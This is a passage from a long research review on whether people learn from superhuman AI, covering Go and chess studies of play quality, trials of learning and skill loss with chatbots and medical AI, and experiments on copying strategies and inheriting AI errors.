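In a hypothetical game, if the program's move would give the player a 54% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 51%, the loss is three percentage points. A player who chooses the program's move loses nothing. The loss from a poor step in the planning tutor is calculated the same way, using expected points instead of winning chances.

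Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) checked in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that the measure tracks real differences in play. Winners lost 3.43 points per move on average, and losers 3.88. They also examined a known case of cheating, in which a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament match in September 2020 and later confessed. Her average loss over the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches.

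The measure exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post by the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, gives an example using the bonus points that White receives for moving second. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's program gives White a 60% chance of winning with a bonus of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points at the start of an even game. Later on, a player whose chance has already fallen to 10% cannot lose another 15 percentage points, however bad the next move is. The measure is more reliable for comparing the same stage of the game in different years, which is how researchers have mostly used it.

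### How much players improved, and when

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) has the longest record. It covers more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo scored each move by simulating 10,000 ways the game might go. The quality of play was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose after 2016–2017.

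They also singled out the "novel" move in each game, the first to produce a sequence that nobody in the database had played before. After the programs arrived, novel moves improved by about 1.11 percentage points and other moves by about 0.60. The published estimates imply that novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves and were still 0.09 points worse afterwards. This doesn't quite support the claim in Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* that novel moves went on to contribute more to good play than familiar ones.

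In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, covering the first 30 moves of each game. Before February 2017, when Leela became the first superhuman program that anyone could download, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less per move, a reduction of roughly 30%.

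That is a substantial change because it adds up over the 15 moves each player makes in the first 30. A player's total loss over those 15 moves fell from about 37 points to 26, although the opponent's mistakes would offset some of this loss. Players also made about a third fewer errors that cut their chance of winning by ten points or more. The gain was small in the first few months and grew over the next three years.

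Players under 27 improved the most. Their average loss fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than that of older players, depending on the statistical model. Choi and colleagues had no records of who used the programs, so they could only infer that younger players used them more. Professionals in China and South Korea also improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower.

Skill made less difference. The weakest fifth of players closed up to 49% of their gap with the program, and the strongest tenth up to 45%. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, had no visible effect on professionals' play, so having a computer to practise with was not enough to improve it.

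All these scores depend on a program's evaluation of play, so game results are a useful check. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. After adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate that the programs' release raised younger players' chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that increase.

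### Players who had no access to the programs

Something other than the programs might have improved professional play around 2017. To test this, Shin, Kim and Kim used South Korea's military service, which most young men do for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in the army could play only about one tournament match a month, and they lacked the time and the powerful computers to study with the programs.

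The researchers compared players who were in military service when the programs appeared with players who were not. After open-source programs became widely available in October 2017, the average loss of players with access fell by 0.28 points more than that of players without it (95% confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.46). Between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and October 2017, the difference was only 0.08 points, which could easily have been chance.

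Army life might itself have made players worse, so the researchers repeated the comparison for players who served in 2015, before any superhuman program existed, and found no significant difference. The confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.26 points, so military service could still explain part of the later difference, though probably not all of it. Soldiers were also cut off from colleagues who were discussing the programs' ideas. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole change in how professionals studied, not just of owning the software.

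This is good evidence that the programs caused some of the improvement. It doesn't show whether players memorised the programs' moves or learned the ideas behind them, because a soldier without a program could do neither.

For a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could see its moves but not run the program, and their play hardly changed. Once open-source programs were available, they could see several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. They could also try their own moves and see how the program exploited any mistakes. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning process and not from its actions alone.

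That conclusion goes a little too far. The programs displayed their calculations but didn't give reasons as a teacher would. The new tools also let players check any position, including their own mistakes, as often as they wanted. Players may have improved because they got much more feedback, or because they had more time to adapt.

### The dispute over memorising

Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether players had merely memorised the programs' moves. The first three objections in the table come from tuesdaybornwhale, and the fourth extends the same argument.

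| Test | Result | How memorising could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the moves that match KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total | Quality still rose | Players may have memorised other moves that are almost as good |
| Look at moves 21 to 50, when nearly every whole-board sequence is new | Quality still rose | Each corner may be familiar even when the whole board is new |
| Look at replies to an opponent who has just departed from KataGo's choice | Quality still rose | Players study the replies to common alternatives too |
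| Add 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, then look for novel moves again | Novelty still rose | Familiar corner patterns can combine into boards that are not in the database |

The disagreement is about what Go players memorise. In chess, an opening involves the whole board, so the first new move can take both players beyond what they have studied. Go players instead memorise *joseki*, standard sequences for a single corner. Early in the game the corners barely affect one another, so a player can play one memorised sequence after another even when the whole-board position has never occurred before.

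This makes the novelty measure misleading. It is 60 minus the number of the first novel move, so a game that departs from the database at move 10 scores 50. Chess researchers use the same idea. tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game that departed from a database of 80,000 games at move 7, even though both players were still using memorised corner moves at move 36. Players who all memorised the same ten corner patterns would keep producing "novel" games, because ten patterns can fill four corners in 10,000 ways, ignoring symmetry and the order of play.

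The first test is the strongest because it shows that players did not improve only by copying the best move exactly. But it can't distinguish a player who understood why a move was good from one who remembered that KataGo rated it second. Moves in local positions that nobody had studied would provide a more convincing test.

The later part of the game is the best available substitute, and the evidence there favours memorising. Shin, Kim and Kim examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. They saw a clear fall in average loss in moves 1 to 50, but not in moves 51 to 140. Players lost the most per move in the middle game, so they had more room to improve there.

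Choi and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Younger players' additional gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. The second average includes the first 30 moves, so if every move counts equally, the two figures imply an additional gain of only about 0.02 points per move after move 30.

There are other explanations for the concentration in the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that an almost empty board offers too many possibilities for people to assess, so players had relied on convention and had the most to learn in the opening. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and too varied for players to find general principles. If so, players may have tried to learn the programs' middle-game strategy and failed.

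Using a memorised opening also takes some judgement, since the same corner sequence can be good or bad depending on the rest of the board. The records don't show how often professionals chose a sequence to suit the position rather than playing their favourite regardless. Professionals seem to have learned many better opening patterns, and probably something about when to use them. There is little sign that by 2020 they had learned to judge complicated fights more as the programs do.

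### Openings became more alike

If many players study the same answers, their games should grow more similar. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that this happened in the corners of the Go board. They counted standard patterns (the first eight alternating moves in a corner) in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total each year before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. The pattern that became the most popular had been almost unknown before the programs and soon reached 18.7%.

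The researchers also used a common measure of concentration, the sum of each pattern's squared share. It rose from about 0.005, the value that 200 equally popular patterns would give, to about 0.05, the value that 20 would give.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players can better understand why the programs' patterns work and how to continue from them. Top players may also have more time to study, or more to lose from a mistake in the opening. In the same data, players spent less time on standard patterns and more on the later, less predictable part of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home.

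Over a longer period, the programs' influence looks much smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Beheim found no new families of openings comparable to those of the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned styles that had dominated for generations.

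The two studies are compatible because they examine different things. Players can begin in the same corners as before and then play completely different sequences there. Beheim's measure also compares each period with the one before it, so a return to normal means that players stopped switching so quickly, not necessarily that they went back to their old openings.

Later Go programs learned without human games, yet they played first moves much like those professionals had already settled on. In Schut and colleagues' terms, these opening moves were in M ∩ H, the knowledge that people and machines share. The programs' new contributions were in the details of corner play.

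### Top chess players improved without a jump

Chess players had strong programs much earlier than Go players. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used the engine Stockfish to score more than 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021. The games involved the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65.

The top players improved gradually, mostly from the mid-1990s onwards. The correlation between their accuracy and the strength of the best available engine was 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The other two groups each made a sudden jump. The juniors' jump came in about 1999, when home computers could run strong engines and the internet was making game records easy to find, and the study can't separate these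 two influences. The over-65s' jump came in the mid-2010s. It began before the newest engines were available, and it may simply reflect the larger number of their moves in the later data.

The next generation of engines, based on neural networks like AlphaZero's, had no visible effect on how accurately the top players played. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He was unbeaten in 125 games between 2018 and 2020 and more often gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. But by Stockfish's standards, his moves in those years were slightly less accurate than at his peak around 2012–2013. A player can adopt a machine's style without making measurably better decisions, perhaps partly because unfamiliar positions are also hard for opponents.

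Bilalić and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with Go. The first is that chess engines were already far stronger than any person before neural networks arrived, and the new engines were only slightly stronger than the old ones. In Go, the best program available to players went from amateur level to superhuman within a few years, so professionals had much more to learn. The second is that the Go studies included a wider range of players.

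Differences in method may also matter. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game because elite players know them by heart. The Go researchers kept the opening, where they found nearly all the improvement. Beyond the opening, the results for the two games are more alike, and neither shows a sudden improvement among top players after the neural-network programs arrived. The chess data also end in 2021, and the last two years include online play during the pandemic and an unexplained drop in accuracy.

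Bilalić and colleagues cite research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that West German players with access to chess computers in the 1980s improved more than Soviet players without access. Only players weaker than the computers benefited, which fits with Crazy Stone's lack of effect on Go professionals.

### How professionals train in 2026

In February 2026 Michelle Kim reported for MIT Technology Review on how Go players train ten years after AlphaGo's victory. According to an extract in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), players now try to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them. It has become essentially impossible to compete professionally without AI.

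Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, is an extreme case. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that he matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. The website Live in the Future, citing data from the Korean Baduk League, puts his rate at 37.5% and the average for professionals at 28.5%. It also reports that each morning he opens KataGo, looks at the move it recommends and rearranges the stones to work out why.

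Match rates are hard to compare across studies. In Shin and colleagues' historical data, about 40% of all professional moves matched KataGo's choice, more than Shin Jinseo's figure, even though he has not fallen behind past professionals. The historical study covered only the first 60 moves, where agreement is easier, and the league may count moves differently.

Some professionals are unhappy with this way of learning. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told Kim that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. In the same passage, quoted in the chess forum post *Article* (towforce, 2026), another leading player says the program seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Kim writes that even top players do not understand all of its moves. So the best players still have not learned some of the programs' strategy, despite nearly a decade of daily practice.

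Shin Jinseo used both memory and judgement to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he played a corner sequence of more than 50 moves from memory, which settled a quarter of the board. On move 102, although KataGo rated a quieter course higher, he split a large group of its stones in two and started a fight that secured his lead.

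The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts Shin Jin-seo's advantage at the start of the third game at 18.5 points. He won by 11.5 after 221 moves, so he gave up only about seven points to the superhuman program KataGo over a whole game. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that he chose a different opening because he did not want to win the same way twice. In the first game, his estimated chance of winning had passed 99% before he made a serious error in one corner and lost, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

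The two wins show that a person can play well against KataGo long after the memorised moves run out. They don't show how much of that skill came from training with AI, because nobody played a comparable match before 2016. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, believes that without the past decade of learning, a human player would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. Shin Jinseo had also spent months studying KataGo and noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Knowing an opponent's habits is useful, as it was for people who beat Go programs by exploiting a weakness that a machine had found, but it is different from learning the opponent's strategy. After the match, Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap.

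## What skill remains when AI help is taken away?

After AI help ends, people sometimes perform worse than those who never had it, and sometimes better. The trials that found these effects mostly tested ordinary skills, such as working with fractions, using a programming library or reading a scan. In most of them, a good teacher could have supplied nearly all the knowledge the AI did, so the results apply to machine-discovered strategies only by analogy. But unlike the records of professional Go players, these trials include tests of people after their AI help has stopped.

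A low score after AI help is removed can mean that a person learned less with AI than they would have by practising without it, or that they lost a skill they already had. Nearly all the trials measure reduced learning. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who had used AI for only three months.

### Trials in which people learned less

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had a sidebar chatbot that already held the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The others worked alone. Anyone who entered a wrong answer saw the right one. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and set three more. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the group that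 had worked alone. The chatbot group also skipped more of them (20% versus 11%), although a wrong answer carried no penalty.

Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could pass this test by copying from the chatbot, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers instead screened everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% versus 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, with 168 people and reading-comprehension questions, the scores were 76% and 89%.

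The loss was larger among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

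The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them to recognise errors. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Although the participants already knew how to program, those who used AI learned less about the unfamiliar tool.

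The evidence from logic puzzles is weaker. Wu and colleagues had 124 people use clues to put six objects in order, with one point for each solved puzzle. In a 20-minute middle phase, some of them could give up part of a point to have AI reveal where one object belonged. The researchers randomly set this deduction at 0.1 or 0.18 points, and people asked for help about twice as often when it was lower (6.7 times versus 3.3). The researchers then compared how many objects people placed correctly per minute in the first and last phases, when nobody had AI.

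| Help available in the middle phase | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| At the higher price | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| At the lower price | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

People with cheaper help used it more and improved less, but both differences pass only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). All three groups were equally accurate at the end, so if cheaper help did any harm, it made people slower at solving the puzzles.

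*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time spent learning to solve word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who had less freedom to use AI.

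The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised college placement tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%. A 25% drop in the odds would lower a student's chance of getting a question right from 60% to about 53%.

On unsupervised tests the same odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues think it unlikely that anything other than AI could produce both results. But students' use of AI would raise unsupervised scores whatever caused the fall on supervised tests. That fall might have come from a general decline in reading skills, for instance, which could hurt performance on word problems more than on graphs. The researchers could not see which students used AI, so the link between AI use and weaker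 retention is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Trials in which people learned more

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge whether growths on lung scans were cancerous. The trainees heard a one-hour lecture, attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then judged 30 new scans. The AI outlined each growth, listed measurements such as its volume and estimated the probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

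The researchers ran two experiments and varied when trainees had this help. The table compares how well trainees did without it afterwards.

| Earlier AI help | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with no AI at any stage | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the workshop | 71.0% | 67.8% | 3.2 points (0.2 to 6.3) |
| In the workshop, without the measurements | 82.4% | 77.8% | 4.7 points (0.7 to 8.6) |
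| On the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 77.8% | 9.9 points (6.0 to 13.8) |

The first row covers all 30 scans and the other two cover only the last 15, so the rows are not directly comparable. The largest gain came from having the AI's verdict on real cases. The trainees who had the verdict did not just copy it, since on the first 15 scans they disagreed with the AI 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right.

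Their remaining mistakes were also less alike, which matters when several people check the same case. He and colleagues calculated that a majority vote of three trainees would be right 93% of the time on the last 15 scans if the trainees had had the AI on the first 15, and 82% of the time if they had never had it. Help in the workshop improved individual accuracy but left trainees more likely to go wrong on the same scans than independent judges would be, so combining their votes helped less.

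Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain from using AI that partly lasted for a week. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students could read and search the web, but only half could use AI. Supervisors watched the room, and everyone then took a test without help.

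The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. On a new test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. In standard deviations, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.21, a smaller proportional drop because scores on the second test were less spread out. An earlier version of the study reported a first gain of 0.27, most of which Fan describes as lasting. By the current figures, about half of the percentage-point gain lasted, and the gain after a week falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

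Some students broke the rules on the first test, and those with AI access did so more often. Leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so the smaller, later gain is more trustworthy.

Students who had worked with AI rated their own knowledge no higher than those who had worked without it did. The students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect.

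Gains like these are fairly common. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised studies in which people learned with AI and took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many studies in this field use AI systems adapted for teaching, so the average may overstate the gain from an ordinary chatbot.

The benefit may also depend on what the learner already knows. Autor registered a trial of a tool that drafts and critiques patent claims in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Contractor and Reyes report that, in what appears to be the same trial, senior lawyers later did better work without the tool, but junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers may have been better able to see why a draft was good, though the result does not establish that.

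### Hints and answers

In several of these trials, people who asked the AI for hints or explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had worked alone solved 77%, so even asking for hints was no better than working alone.

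However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, so differences in ability or motivation could account for much of the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. People who said they had ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people who had no chatbot. They had received no more help, so they were probably more able or more motivated. All the groups had similar scores beforehand, but on only three easy problems, which could have missed such differences.

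Shen and Tamkin's comparison has the same weakness and much smaller groups. They watched screen recordings of programmers and sorted them into six patterns of AI use. Three patterns, with 12 people in total, relied on AI to write or repair code, and their average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The 12 people in the other three patterns asked for explanations or only about concepts, and the averages for those patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. The 86% average came from just two people, who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code.

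Contractor and Reyes classified only about six students as having used AI purely to do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when the same six or so students had to write without AI, that advantage had disappeared.

Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help provide better evidence. Fan describes one that Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the kitchen game, ran with other colleagues. They randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school mathematics students to use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints, or no AI.

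| Help during practice | Practice score, relative to no AI | Later exam score without AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The hints seem to have prevented the harm without producing a lasting benefit. Teachers designed the hints, so the two chatbots differed in teaching quality as well as in whether they gave away the answer.

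Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that each gave learners the same AI tool and steered a random subset of them away from letting it do the work. The methods included written advice, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In four experiments, the steered learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher than the others on a later test. In the other two, steering had no detectable effect on learning.

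Random assignment therefore supports the claim that the form of the help matters, but it does not show that independent thinking is the reason, because researchers did not randomly assign how much people thought. As Fan points out, a student assigned to receive hints can still follow them passively, and a student who receives an answer can still work out why it is right.

### Other reasons for the difference

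The difference between hints and answers doesn't explain every result, because the trainees reading lung scans saw the AI's verdict on each case and still learned. He and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned because the scan stayed in view and they had to make the final diagnosis. A programmer can paste in finished code and complete the task without reading the code.

Incentives may also have mattered. Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount however many problems they solved. Shen and Tamkin also paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, gave students a lottery ticket for every correct test answer, and He and colleagues gave cash awards to the top 3% of trainees. People with a reason to learn from the AI may have attended to it more closely.

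A third possibility is that the groups without AI had very different opportunities to learn. People who worked alone on fractions saw the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, so they could learn well from practice alone, and the chatbot made that practice easy to skip. Trainees who judged scans alone apparently were not corrected. The AI's verdicts, though sometimes wrong, gave the other trainees information they could not have got from practice.

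If that is the reason, learning a machine-discovered strategy should be more like reading the scans than solving the fractions. People rarely find such a strategy through practice alone, as with the reward network, so AI help would displace little learning. The warning from the fraction experiments would then apply mainly after the demonstration, when people need to try the strategy for themselves.

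These explanations come from comparing separate studies, which also differed in their subjects, participants and AI systems. None of the trials varied the incentives or the feedback to see whether a loss would turn into a gain.

The time students spend learning may matter as much as any of this. Contractor and Reyes kept both groups in the room, and both spent about the same time learning, though students with AI spent a little less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In ordinary coursework, students can use AI to finish early, as the ALEKS records suggest many did. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against treating their result as evidence that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

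### Losing a skill that was already there

Experienced doctors provide the most direct evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tracked this measure at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths.

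The study looked only at examinations done without AI, by 19 experienced doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to HMP Global Learning Network, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in a statistical model that included patients' age and sex.

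The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had AI, they decided at random which examinations would use it, so the drop is unlikely to have come from doctors saving the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over those months, so a change in the season, the mix of patients or something else at the centres between the two periods could have contributed to the drop.

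The drop was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

If the decline is real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it, because the doctors did only about a fifth fewer unaided examinations in the second period. They may have become used to the AI marking growths for them and searched less carefully when it was off. Their attention might recover quickly if the AI were removed for good, but three months of data can't show that, because the doctors were still using the AI at other times.

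*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. Following doctors forward in time would test this better than looking back at old records. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes such a trial. It includes doctors with different levels of experience and counts examinations that find a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

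### How long the effects last

Most of the unaided tests came within minutes of the AI help, including those on fractions, reading, programming, logic puzzles and lung scans. They therefore provide little evidence about retention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the losses they measured might disappear within hours or days. The gains in reading lung scans might also disappear.

A test after a week is better, but people forget things whether or not they had AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the average score of students who had no AI fell from 57% on the first test to 50% on the second, although harder questions may explain some of the drop. Students who had AI scored higher, but their lead roughly halved over the same week. Both estimates of the lead are uncertain and the change could be due to chance (p = 0.32), so it isn't clear whether knowledge gained with AI fades faster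 than other knowledge.

Fan reports that Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, the longest delay in these trials. Students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. That figure alone does not show whether the gap grew over time or was there from the start.

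The ALEKS records cover several years, but they compare different students tested in different quarters, so they cannot show how quickly any one student forgot. The colonoscopy study likewise covered three months of AI use and did not measure how much skill remained three months after that use stopped.

The evidence on strategies discovered by AI systems covers an even shorter time. The longest delay before a retest was one day, in the experiment with the planning tutor. None of these studies retested people after six months or a year without the AI or any reason to use what they had learned. The lack of such tests matters most for strategies that people rarely need, because a professional who uses a strategy every week regularly practices recalling it.

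## Can people adopt an AI strategy without understanding it?

People can adopt a strategy without understanding it, and they may keep an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. In one experiment, successive participants built faster and faster wheels while learning almost nothing about the physics. In other experiments, people who had worked with a faulty AI system kept making its errors when they worked without it.

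Using a strategy, knowing why it works and knowing when it fails are separate abilities. In the reward network, a player who takes the losses first is using the strategy. About two in five learners could also describe it, and some of them may have worked out why it works, which is that the big rewards lie beyond the losses. But nobody in the main experiment could have learned when it fails, because the researchers excluded networks where taking the losses did not help. A person can also know when something fails without knowing why it works. For example, a cook may know that a sauce splits when it boils without knowing any chemistry.

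### Faster wheels without better physics

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which 140 students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set to any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Two things determine the speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and extra weight towards the upper right gives it a push at the start. These conflict because moving a weight outwards for the push also makes the wheel harder to spin.

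Half of the students formed 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first in each chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Each person then took a test, predicting for ten pairs of wheels which would be faster or whether they would be equally fast. Guessing would give an average score of about 3.3.

| Measure | First person in the chain | Fifth person |
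|---|---|---|
| Average speed (the maximum was about 154) | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The last people in the chains built much better wheels than the first without understanding them any better. They could start from a good wheel, change it a little and keep whatever was faster. However, the 95% interval for the change in understanding runs from a fall of 0.34 to a rise of 0.25 per generation, so a rise of about one question in ten over the whole chain is still possible.

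The other 14 chains could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved no faster, because most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. People who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. They had mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to see the other factor's effect. People without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge, which suggests that trying a narrow range of wheels caused the gap.

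### Replies to the wheel experiment

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the critic Morin, who objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The results support this objection, since the students scored above chance on the test and tended to avoid arrangements that would slow the wheel down in both ways. Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, still thinks the evidence on balance favours the gradual accumulation of copied improvements.

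Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues report a different result in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. Their participants also improved a physical system over several generations, but received only partial or degraded information from the people before them. This time, understanding rose along with performance. Osiurak and colleagues argue that people use technical reasoning to reconstruct a solution from what they know about how it works, rather than copying it blindly.

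Both results could be right. Derex's students saw the exact wheels and speeds, so copying was enough, whereas people with an incomplete record have to work out what is missing. It is also unclear whether understanding led to better systems in the second experiment or better systems were easier to understand.

Much like Derex's students, someone who copies a high-scoring machine from exact replays may get good results as long as conditions stay the same. For example, extra weight at the wheel's upper right helps because the track slopes down to the right. If the track sloped the other way, the same wheel could start by rolling uphill, and a person who had only copied it would have no warning. Similarly, some people who learned a planning strategy from an automated tutor kept using it where it did not work especially well.

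A tip or rule that researchers extract from an AI system is also an incomplete theory, so it might narrow what people try. But in the kitchen game, players given the best tip discovered parts of the strategy that the tip left out.

### Keeping an AI system's mistakes

Copying is a bigger problem when the strategy is bad. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They learned a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. Some then saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system above each picture. In the first two experiments, the recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

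In the second experiment, with 199 people, the AI was then switched off for everyone who had been using it. In the third, half of the 197 people worked with the AI first and then alone, and the other half did the reverse. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the test with some changes. In the last of its three new experiments, 243 people either used the AI with a warning that such systems can be wrong, used it without the warning, or never had it. The table gives the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

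| Experiment | While using the AI | Afterwards, without it | Comparison group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, with warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

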